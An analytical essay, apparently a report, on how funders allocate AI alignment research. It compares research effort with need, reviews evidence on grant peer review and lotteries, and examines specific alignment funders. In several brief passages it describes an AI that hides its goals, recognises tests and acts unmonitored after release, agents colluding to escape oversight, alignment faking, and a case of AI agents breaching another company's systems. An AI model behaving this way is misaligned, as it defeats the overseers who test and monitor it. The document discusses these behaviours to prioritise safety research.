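Some scientists object to comparing research with the need for it at all. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that science advances best when researchers choose their own problems, and that steering it towards other goals only holds it back. Sarewitz and Pielke reply that studies of successful innovation usually find constant contact between those who produce knowledge and those who use it. They accept that basic research can have uses nobody foresaw, but say that these take decades to emerge.

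### Rice

Ciarli and Ràfols (2018), in *The Relation between Research Priorities and Societal Demands*, tested whether countries study the problems they have with rice. They took 105,356 documents published between 1983 and 2012 from CAB Abstracts, an agricultural database whose librarians tag each document with standard terms. An algorithm grouped terms that often appear together into six topics: pests and weeds, plant nutrition and yields, traditional genetics, genomics, human nutrition and food technology, and farming practices with their social and economic effects.

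They then measured how much each country specialised in each topic. If genomics makes up 30% of a country's rice papers and 20% of the world's, the country's index for genomics is 1.5. They measured needs with national statistics such as rice yields, calories people got from rice, and the shares of the crop that people ate, exported or kept as seed. They estimated how specialisation varied with these needs over 28 years. The estimates covered 11 countries for the uses of rice and 16 for the other needs.

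Some research matched the need. Countries with low yields specialised more in research on yields, traditional genetics and farming practices. But countries where people got more of their calories from rice specialised less in research on human nutrition and food technology. Genomics, which had the most papers in recent years, was unrelated to nearly all the needs, although it was positively associated with undernourishment in a smaller group of countries. Ciarli and Ràfols conclude that needs explain research priorities only to a limited extent.

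These results depend on how well the measures capture need. Countries that used more pesticide did less research on pests and weeds, which Ciarli and Ràfols find surprising. But heavy pesticide use could mean either that farmers need help with pests or that they already have a remedy. The result on nutrition may depend heavily on a few countries, such as Nigeria and Egypt, where rice became a bigger part of the diet. The statistical model removes permanent differences between countries, so it relies on changes over time, and calories from rice hardly changed in most of the countries.

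### Disease

Health researchers have a better measure of need, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (Evans, Shim and Ioannidis, 2014) compared the DALYs caused by 111 conditions in 2002 and 2004 with the number of medical articles published on each condition a year later. It also estimated the market for treating each condition by multiplying the DALYs in each country by the country's average income.

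Worldwide, an extra 10 million DALYs was associated with 5.1% fewer articles, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.7% fewer to 1.0% more, so there may be no relationship. The abstract reports a significant negative relationship for every type of article, but in the main results it is clear only for clinical trials, and it weakens when the model controls for the amount of existing research on a condition. An extra $10 billion in market size was associated with 3.6% more articles, or 1.3% more in a model that also controlled for past research and broad categories of disease.

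Within individual countries, by contrast, an extra 10 million DALYs lost to a condition went with 74% more articles on it by that country's researchers, though the interval is wide, from 17% to 131%. Evans and colleagues explain the contrast by the fact that researchers mostly study the diseases of their own country, and rich countries publish most of the research. The world can therefore neglect malaria even if every country responds sensibly to its own needs.

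The alignment field could neglect multi-agent safety in the same way if each company mainly studies the failures of its own products.

Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, made a similar comparison for 134 diseases, using papers from 2010 to 2014. They sorted the diseases by how much heavier the burden per person was in poorer countries. The two ends of their scale cause about the same share of the world's burden but get very different amounts of research:

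| | Heavier burden in rich countries | Burden almost only in poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Breast cancer, Alzheimer's disease | Malaria, diarrhoeal diseases |
| Number of diseases | 34 | 24 |
| Share of world burden | 13% | 14% |
| Share of papers | 34% | 4% |

Diseases of rich countries therefore get roughly ten times as many papers per DALY. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues also looked at papers that 23 large drug companies had written or funded. They expected companies to follow the market, but were surprised that public research had much the same priorities, because public funding is meant partly to pay for what the market neglects. A foundation that funds alignment should check whether its grants are spread across problems in the same way as AI companies' own research. If they are, it may be adding to work that would happen anyway.

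### What shapes research when need does not

Statistics like these show a mismatch but not its cause. Wallace and Rafols looked for one in *Institutional shaping of research priorities*, a case study of avian influenza, which has attracted a lot of research money since outbreaks in 2003. They interviewed people with a stake in the subject and compared what the interviewees expected from research with what scientists were studying. The interviewees disagreed widely about what research was for. Wallace and Rafols found three institutional influences on the research: the priorities of drug companies, the pressure on researchers to publish and win grants, and the mandates of public health and policy organisations. Expected benefits to society did not directly drive the research.

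Alignment research probably has its own versions of these pressures: companies' product plans, academics' need for publishable results and the remits of government institutes. If they cause a gap in the research, telling researchers about it will not be enough to fill it. A funder might need to pay for longer projects, or persuade a conference to accept a different kind of paper.

### Where the comparison can go wrong

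The count of research may be wrong. In *Under-reporting research relevant to local needs in the global south*, Rafols, Ciarli and Chavarro compared CAB Abstracts with Web of Science and Scopus. The two commercial databases under-represented rice research on production, plant characteristics, and pests and diseases, all of which matter to small farmers. An analyst who relied on them would have seen gaps where local researchers were already working. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues used Web of Science for part of their study and acknowledge that it under-represents poorer countries. The database may therefore explain some of the tenfold difference, but probably not most of it.

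A heavy burden also doesn't prove that more research would help. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues mention complications of pregnancy and childbirth, for which medical solutions exist but do not reach everyone who needs them. Other problems may be so hard that extra researchers would achieve nothing for years. An analyst should therefore compare the research on a problem with the harm research could realistically prevent, which is smaller than the total harm and much harder to estimate.

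A country with little malaria research of its own can also use what other countries publish. Just 3% of rich countries' papers are about diseases found almost only in poorer countries, but those papers make up 58% of all research on such diseases. Alignment results can likewise be shared between organisations and academic fields, so a company without an interpretability team can still use published tools.

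But knowledge doesn't always transfer between settings. Evans and colleagues cite a trial of emergency fluids for African children with severe infections. Doctors had long recommended the treatment, but the trial found that it increased deaths in the short term. Similarly, a monitor that works on one company's model may fail on another's, so research that looks redundant may be necessary.

### What could take the place of disease burden

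Epidemiologists can count the years of life lost to malaria because people have already died of it. Nobody can count the harm from a future AI system that escapes human control, so analysts need a substitute for the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). There are at least three candidates.

One way to identify the need for research is to write a threat model, an account of how a harm would come about. For example, a model might acquire a goal its developers didn't intend, recognise when they are testing it, behave well until its release, and then act on the goal while nobody is monitoring it. Each step suggests a need, such as tests that a model can't recognise or monitoring that continues after release. Threat models connect harms to research better than the other approaches do. However, they don't supply probabilities, and researchers may well choose steps that suit the methods they already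 use.

Another candidate is an expert ranking of risks. For Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi exercise with 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert who gave the levels 5, 10, 35, 30 and 20 points would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the average severity at 3.5. These five risks had the highest averages if governments and companies took no additional measures:

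| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The severity scores are practically tied. The experts also ranked the risks differently when Saeri and colleagues asked them each to choose three main concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27% of experts, and false information dropped out of the top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth for severity.

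This ranking would be a poor replacement for the DALY in alignment. The experts counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so human extinction gets the same score as a very expensive computer failure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. The categories also overlap. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes deception in both dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals, so research on it would reduce two of the risks. Alignment research can do little about other risks, such as the environmental harm from data centres.

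The experts also did not estimate how far research could reduce each risk, but they did estimate the risks again assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures. The chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals fell by 8 percentage points to 9%, and the chance of catastrophe from competition fell by 10 points to 7%. These reductions are a poor measure of tractability because, as Saeri and colleagues warn, larger risks have more room to fall.

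The last candidate is a list of unsolved problems. According to *Methodology*, the 2025 Shallow Review labels agendas with problems from a list by a researcher known as Davidad. Such a list is specific enough for planning research, because a team can work on "detecting hidden aims" but not on "catastrophe". However, the labels don't show how likely an agenda is to succeed, and they can't show that one problem matters ten times as much as another. A useful comparison would probably combine all three candidates. Threat models can suggest which problems belong on the list, and experts can then estimate how much harm depends on each.

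### A small example

The following numbers are invented. A field has 100 researchers, who work on four problems through five agendas:

| Problem | Probes inside models | Reasoning monitors | Behavioural tests | Human feedback | Multi-agent simulations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models hide their aims | 25 | 20 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Agents collude | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Models discriminate | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
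| Models flatter users | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the cells are empty, but an empty cell is not by itself evidence of a gap in research. For example, nobody uses reasoning monitors against discrimination, and perhaps nobody should. The row totals are more informative, and two of them are very low.

Discrimination appears to be a gap only because lists of alignment researchers omit another 100 people who study it in university departments of statistics, law and ethics. Collusion is a true gap because nobody outside the field works on it, specialists think a few years' research could produce a detection method, and companies that run agents say they would use one.

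The row for hidden aims lists 70 people and three different methods, but all three methods could fail for the same reason. Suppose that all three teams develop their methods on models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive. If there is a 40% chance that deception in other models looks too different for any of these methods to work, the chance that at least one succeeds is at most 60%, however many people join the teams. The next researcher might do more good by working on a method that limits what a model can do, whatever its aims.

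To compare the rows, a funder needs to know how much each problem matters. Suppose two groups each divide 100 points of need among the four problems. One group worries mostly about AI systems taking control and the other about harm to society from the systems people already use. Dividing the number of researchers by the points gives a figure much like papers per DALY:

| Problem | Researchers, including outsiders | Points, takeover group | Researchers per point | Points, society group | Researchers per point |
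|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models hide their aims | 70 | 50 | 1.4 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Agents collude | 5 | 30 | 0.17 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Models discriminate | 105 | 10 | 10.5 | 35 | 3.0 |
| Models flatter users | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 50 | 0.4 |

The biggest gap is collusion for the takeover group and flattery for the society group, even though the number of researchers on each topic is the same in both comparisons. Flattery has four times as many researchers as collusion, so it is the bigger gap only for someone who thinks it matters more than four times as much. Knowing this threshold lets the two groups argue about one comparison instead of the whole table.

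Counting outsiders matters just as much. If they were left out, discrimination would have only 0.14 researchers per point for the society group, and a funder who shared that group's view would send money to the most crowded of the four problems. The figures are also not adjusted for how difficult each problem is. If preventing the same amount of harm took only a tenth as many people for collusion as for hidden aims, five researchers might be enough for collusion.

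### Why people disagree about the need

Both groups could say they want aligned AI. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three things people mean by this. For task reliability, an AI system must do what its developers or users want. For social judiciousness, it must not create or worsen harmful trends in society, which depends on how people use the system as well as on the model itself. For takeover avoidance, a future system much more capable than people must not pursue goals that conflict with theirs.

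These aims can conflict. A recommendation system that keeps people clicking may do what its developers want, and so succeed at task reliability, but fail at social judiciousness by making users addicted or more polarised. Reducing a model's factual errors helps with the first two aims, because the model becomes more useful and spreads less misinformation. But someone worried about takeover may object that fewer errors also make the model more competent, and therefore more dangerous if its goals are bad. Similarly, training a model to write inoffensive reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions.

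Work on flattery shows how this affects the invented table. Jha and colleagues suggest that a model may need better access to the facts to stop agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs. That access could also make the model more aware of its own situation, including whether somebody is testing it. If so, some of the 20 people working on flattery are making hidden aims harder to detect. The table counts their effort in the flattery row but leaves out the damage to work on hidden aims. A better version would let specialists mark the cells where progress on one problem could set back another.

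No one knows how often such conflicts occur. Jha and colleagues argue from examples, and accept that some work, such as removing harmful material from training data, serves several aims. They ask anyone who thinks the aims are broadly complementary to argue for that view. That seems one-sided, since a few possible conflicts don't show that conflict is common. But they also propose testable questions, such as whether methods that reduce factual errors also improve the abilities a model would need to deceive people. Experiments on this would be worth funding, because the answer affects how to judge a large part of the portfolio.

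Jha and colleagues also point out that the disagreement is about facts as well as values. Hardly anyone wants an AI takeover, so people who give it little weight mostly think it implausible. Evidence about how models behave could therefore bring the two groups' points closer together. Some difference would remain, because people would still disagree about how to compare discrimination today with a catastrophe that may never happen.

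### One ranking or several maps

Funders can respond to this disagreement by seeking a single ranking of needs or by keeping a separate map for each view. A single ranking suits a funder with one budget to divide, and outsiders can check whether the funder followed it. The DALY, a common measure of disease burden, contains disputed judgements about how bad different disabilities are, but without something like it nobody could have shown that some diseases get ten times as much research as others for the same burden.

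The DALY works partly because nearly everybody agrees that illness and early death are bad. In alignment, a single ranking would have to average views that differ much more. If the two groups in the example average their points, collusion has 0.29 researchers per point and flattery has 0.67. Collusion is then the biggest gap, and the result doesn't show that half the participants considered flattery far more urgent.

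In *Addressing societal challenges*, Rafols argues that when people dispute both the problem and the solution, analysts should map the different directions of research instead of calculating an average. He thinks public money should favour directions that seem better for society and are underfunded by private companies.

A funder can still reach a decision with several maps. Relative to need, collusion is one of the two least-staffed problems on both groups' maps, so a funder can support it without settling their dispute. Discrimination has at least three researchers per point on both maps and can probably wait. The dispute matters mainly for flattery, which is the worst gap on one map and fairly well staffed on the other. For flattery, the funder has to take a side, split the money or pay for research that might change one group's mind.

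A funder with enough maps could find one to justify any grant. To prevent this, the funder could publish the maps and the weights before inviting proposals. Somebody also has to decide whose views deserve a map. The judgments in the MIT exercise came from experts, although they considered users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks. Sarewitz and Pielke's ideal is a process, described by Kitcher, in which representatives of all the relevant viewpoints decide together what science should study. In a practical version, a panel of ordinary people might decide how bad each outcome would be, while specialists estimate how likely it is and how much research could reduce it.

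## Experiments on how funders choose projects

A funder's portfolio results from many separate decisions to accept or reject applications. Most research funders rely on peer review for these decisions, in which other researchers read and score the applications. Several teams have tested how well peer review works, either by running experiments or by finding cases where a funder's ordinary rules happened to create a useful comparison. Almost all the evidence comes from medicine, and even there it is patchy. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites a systematic review that found "little empirical evidence on the effects of grant-giving peer review".

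### Whether reviewers can predict success

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives many applications a percentile score, with 0 the best. Two teams used the same NIH data to test whether these scores predict results, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, linked more than 130,000 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 to the papers and patents that followed. A peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. This held after they controlled for applicants' publication records, institutions and career stages, so the reviewers seemed to give funders information they couldn't get from a CV.

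*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) analyzes only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. A random grant from the more-cited half has a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

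The results differ partly because Li and Agha included grants with scores worse than 40, which would have little chance of funding today. Reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones more easily than they can rank the strong ones. The two teams also emphasised different things. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, each percentile point was still associated with 9.6 citations on average, so a grant with a score of 5 should collect about 96 more citations than one with a score of 15. This is a large difference, given that the median grant had about 128 citations. But citations varied so much between grants, with a standard deviation of roughly 600, that the difference is almost impossible to detect in individual grants.

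Better-scored grants do better on average, so a funder should give scores some weight, but it shouldn't expect them to rank two strong applications correctly. A funder with only 60 grants also couldn't tell from its own results whether its reviewers were good at judging applications.

Neither team could observe what the rejected applications would have produced. Both also relied on publications and citations, which would undervalue an alignment group that wrote a single paper showing that a popular safety method cannot work.

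### One application, different reviewers

Reviewers' predictions are weak partly because reviewers disagree. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications for cancer research, each assessed by several reviewers. Two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different ones, so an application's score depended more on the reviewer than on the proposal. However, the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, some after revision, so the reviewers had no plainly bad ones to agree about.

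Reviewers agree more about bad applications than good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Greater expertise did not change this pattern.

Researchers usually measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. A value of 0.75 or more counts as good. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, cite a figure of 0.26 for a single reviewer at the Austrian Science Fund. Averaging several reviewers' scores raises the reliability to

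R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation for one reviewer and k is the number of reviewers. With ρ at 0.26, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.51, and it takes nine to reach 0.75. For a fund with 800 applications, that would mean 7,200 reviews.

Hesselberg and colleagues also analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders to find out why reviewers disagree. Stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing eccentric reviewers would do little to reduce it. The applications accounted for 24.1%, and more than half remained unexplained. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected hand-picked specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists agreed slightly less. The researchers expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to reduce disagreement only slightly.

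Reviewer agreement isn't always low. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that reviewers of a large European fellowship scheme generally agreed, even before they discussed the applications. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that reviewers disagree most about the best applications. Agreement also doesn't make a panel accurate, because reviewers who share a theory of alignment will give similar scores and may all be wrong.

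### Close experts and new ideas

Random disagreement makes a funder's choices less reliable, but a systematic bias can push a whole portfolio in one direction. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested for two such biases by running part of a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 accomplished researchers, about a third of whom had published on the competition's disease area, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. The reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing it.

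Boudreau and colleagues measured how close a reviewer was to a proposal by comparing the standard medical keywords for the reviewer's papers with those for the proposal. The most distant reviewers gave scores 0.9 points higher than the closest ones, after controlling for each reviewer's general generosity and each proposal's quality. If only the closest experts had scored the proposals, the average proposal would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking. Experts probably give lower scores because they notice more faults, since a proposal's practical problems are visible mainly to someone who has tried similar work, while its benefits are fairly plain to anyone.

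Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, all else being equal. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

The result for novelty is weaker evidence of bias than the result for closeness. Because reviewers and proposals were matched at random, we can be fairly confident that closeness itself lowers scores. But researchers can't randomly vary a proposal's novelty while leaving the rest of it unchanged. Boudreau and colleagues relied instead on statistical controls, which they had for only 689 of the 2,130 reviews, and they accept that highly novel ideas may really be less likely to succeed. Even then, a funder might want to support some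 of them, because Weitzman's rule can favour an unlikely option if its success would be valuable enough.

If interpretability researchers review every application to an alignment fund, they may judge interpretability projects more harshly than projects on economics or law, because they see more of the faults. This complicates the worry that experts overrate their own fields, since a researcher can think that interpretability is vital and that most proposals for it are poor. But Boudreau and colleagues cite a study of NIH committees that found a bias in favour of closely related researchers. Those committees knew who the applicants were and discussed them together, so professional loyalty could influence their decisions more.

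### Freedom and patience

Funders choose the terms of a grant as well as its recipient. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder that supports people instead of projects. The institute funds its investigators for long periods, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and goals the applicant sets out in advance.

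Azoulay and colleagues compared around 70 Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators, appointed in the mid-1990s, with nearly 400 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records looked most like the investigators'. They estimated that a Hughes appointment led a scientist to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work. An increase in both highly cited and poorly cited papers is what we would expect if the investigators were taking bigger risks.

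Matching can make the two groups similar only in what the records show, such as past papers and grants. The institute picks scientists for their promise and may well see signs of it that no record contains, in which case some of the 96% would have happened anyway. An appointment also brings more money and prestige, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of patience. A cleaner test would give finalists of similar promise the same amount of money and randomly assign some of them stricter terms.

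All the scientists in the study were already very successful. The result therefore supports giving long, flexible grants to alignment researchers with an excellent record, but it is weaker evidence for giving them to newcomers. It also doesn't show how patient funders should be if very capable AI may arrive within a few years.

### Paying researchers to change topic

A funder that finds a gap often announces money for that topic and hopes researchers will switch to it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money this takes. The NIH regularly invites applications on specific subjects and offers different amounts of money for them. Myers compared scientists' earlier work with the subjects of these calls to see how far they would shift their research for a given sum.

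Getting scientists to change direction even slightly took a lot of money. This makes sense, because a scientist who changes topic has to learn new methods and loses some of the value of equipment, contacts and half-finished projects. But the calls attracted productive scientists, and Myers estimated that their productivity might more than offset the extra cost of targeted research.

Small grants on a new topic will therefore mostly attract people who already work close to it. In August 2026, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 in credits on the company's own service for safety research on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The credits could speed up an existing project, but would hardly persuade an economist to spend three years on collusion between AI agents.

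Switching research topics may be easier in alignment than in medicine, since a machine learning researcher can start studying deception without building a new laboratory. Switching is probably harder for a mathematician who needs to learn how language models work, and for anyone whose next job depends on publishing in their original field.

### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't rank strong applications, a funder could use a partial lottery. Reviewers remove the weak applications and sometimes pick out a few exceptional ones, and the funder chooses at random among the rest. Fang and colleagues suggested choosing at random within the top 20% to save reviewers' time, and *Research Funding* makes the same argument at greater length.

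How much a funder loses by using a lottery depends on how well reviewers predict results. Suppose a funder has 100 sound applications and enough money for 60, and that their quality follows a bell curve. If scores are as weakly correlated with results as they were for strong NIH applications (about 0.09), funding the top 60 instead of drawing lots improves the average project by only 0.06 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.5, the gain is 0.32 standard deviations, which most funders would not want to give up.

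The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding* (Liu et al., 2020) surveyed applicants for these grants and received 126 replies, a response rate of 39%. Of the respondents, 63% accepted a lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it, but only 40% wanted one for other kinds of grant. Applicants who had won funding were more supportive than those who hadn't. Most respondents said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their application, which weakens the claim that lotteries save researchers' time.

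A survey of applicants can't show whether a lottery funds better research. However, a lottery does provide the comparison that Azoulay and colleagues lacked, because the winners and losers differ only by chance. A funder that follows both groups for several years can estimate what its grants achieved. The British Academy could do this with the small humanities and social science grants it began awarding by lottery in 2022.

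Lotteries protect unusual ideas only if those ideas get past the reviewers who decide which applications enter the draw. Lotteries also select projects without regard to the rest of the portfolio, so a draw might by chance pick mostly interpretability projects, including several that depend on the same assumption. The funder could avoid this by grouping applications by agenda and holding a separate draw for each group.

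### How the Alignment Project chose

The British-led Alignment Project used expert judgement throughout. UK AISI reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The grants totalled £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each.

Roughly 95% of the rejections therefore came at the first stage. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited applicants at that stage to 500 words on the problem and their approach, and another 500 on their deliverables. Results were due a week after the deadline. Reviewers are reasonably good at rejecting poor applications, so a quick first sort is defensible. But only an eighth of applications were shortlisted, so some of the decisions must have been between quite good proposals. An unfamiliar idea is also harder to explain in 500 words than a new experiment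 with a well-known method.

Assessors used five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team could deliver. Scoring innovation separately gives some protection against the novelty penalty found at the medical school, where reviewers scored only impact. But the other criteria may work against novel projects, because they reward clear outputs, a realistic plan and a good track record, all of which are easier to offer for conventional work.

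Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with a "research sponsor", an expert the fund assigned to them. This probably helped mathematicians and economists who were new to alignment. The sponsors didn't sit on the final panel, so they couldn't vote for projects they had helped to shape. Their advice may have made the proposals more alike, though. Each backer could score applications by its own criteria, which gives some protection against one panel's blind spots, but a corporate backer might favour research useful to its own products.

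The grant terms are closer to the NIH's than to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears and requires milestone reports. The four Canadian projects each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Such terms limit the damage from a bad choice, but they discourage researchers from abandoning a dull plan when they find a better one.

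Applicants also can't count on another chance. The organisers had promised a new round in the summer of 2026, but by August the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. This matters because, by an estimate Boudreau and colleagues cite, applicants drop between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the related research. If alignment is similar, the first round ended at least 250 lines of work, and although many probably deserved to end, nobody can say which.

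Under the five criteria, the panel also judges each proposal on its own merits. The criteria cover whether a proposal fills a gap in knowledge, but not whether it would fail for the same reasons as projects the panel has already chosen, so they don't guard against correlated failure.

### A call with a list of topics

In 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited grant applications in 21 research areas through *A Call for AI Safety Research*. The foundation expected to spend about $40 million in five months, with more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants first submitted 300 words, and the foundation aimed to reply within two weeks. Grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing credits to a new organisation.

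The foundation marked eight areas as favourites, including tests of whether AI systems could collude to escape human oversight and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned during training. It set a high bar for three others: model architectures that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "new moonshots" for aligning systems far more capable than people.

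Researchers can see from a list like this where money is available, and some may move towards a gap as a result. The larger grants could also pay for a real change of topic. But the foundation acknowledged that its choice of areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew, and that it did not claim to show which areas mattered most. At the medical school, knowing a subject made reviewers harsher towards individual proposals. Here, evaluators' familiarity with an area affects which proposals researchers write, and careful scoring later cannot correct that.

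The high bar for moonshots is the clearest risk. The foundation itself thought that existing approaches might all fail for superintelligent systems. If so, the field needs new agendas, but applicants proposing them faced a stricter standard on top of any ordinary prejudice against novelty. The stricter standard has a reasonable defence, since moonshots are hard to evaluate and a generous policy might attract hundreds of bad ones. A small separate budget, awarded by lottery among moonshot proposals that pass a basic check, would limit spending without requiring evaluators to rank them.

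The foundation called the exercise "partly an experiment" on the demand for funding. The exercise had no comparison group, so it could show how many people wanted funding, but not whether the list of topics changed what they worked on.

Staff shortages limit any method that depends on careful investigation. Favaloro, a grantmaker at the foundation, wrote that a staff shortage had held back its technical safety grants for a year or two, although searches for missed opportunities had turned up surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, so this isn't an independent assessment. But if the warning is right, a method that needs less staff time and is slightly worse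 than careful review could do more good, because it would get money to researchers sooner.

### Several people with separate budgets

Some funders give several people separate budgets to distribute. Manifund's small grants to Timaeus came from such a scheme, and Lightcone Commons runs a larger one. Its donors can assign money to evaluators, who debate with one another but recommend projects independently. Evaluators can recommend organisations that never applied, and they receive 2% of the money assigned to them. If two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. For example, a donor giving $6 million and another giving $2 million would pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a $400,000 grant.

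This design protects minority opinions better than a panel does. Suppose each of ten evaluators has a 20% chance of liking an unusual but good project, independently of the others. There is an 89% chance that at least one likes it, but less than a 1% chance that a majority do.

The same arithmetic also helps bad projects. If each evaluator has a 5% chance of being fooled by a worthless project, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be. For most research, the funder loses only the grant, and keeping grants small limits that loss. Letting one enthusiastic evaluator decide is much riskier for work that might speed up dangerous capabilities, so the funder should give other evaluators a veto over such projects.

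Separate budgets also add little diversity if the budget holders think alike. Ten evaluators who read the same forums and worked at the same organisations may all overlook the same agenda. Lightcone Commons gives donors records of the evaluators' work, so donors could check how often two evaluators agree before giving money to both.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

None of these designs protects against a fall in available funding. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) begins with the chance that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen wrote the questions for a strategy summit in October 2026 and collected comments from about five people. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. These are casual estimates, but even a 10% chance is large enough to plan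 for.

Chen suspects that safety funding is heavily exposed to such a crash. The wealth of the OpenAI Foundation and of AI company employees depends on the companies' value. Chen thinks that Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, who plays a similar role for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, probably have a lot of money in AI too. Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund account for about 70% of the philanthropic total that Manifund expects for 2026. If half of a donor's wealth is in AI companies and those holdings lose 80% of their value, the donor loses 40% of their wealth.

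The dependence is likely to grow. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) valued the company's pledge at around $100 billion, assuming a valuation of $2 trillion. At $1.5 trillion the pledge is worth $75 billion, so the expected gift shrank by a quarter before the fund had spent much.

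Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charities. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, predicts that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that this is a projection, not a commitment. Alignment will presumably get only a small part of the money.

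Stan also points out a conflict of interest. OpenAI asked Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If funding for such investigators depends on the value of AI companies, so does the field's capacity to scrutinise those companies. This doesn't show that donors influence anyone's findings, but a researcher who wants to argue that a company should stop selling its best model may worry about reducing the value of donors' shares.

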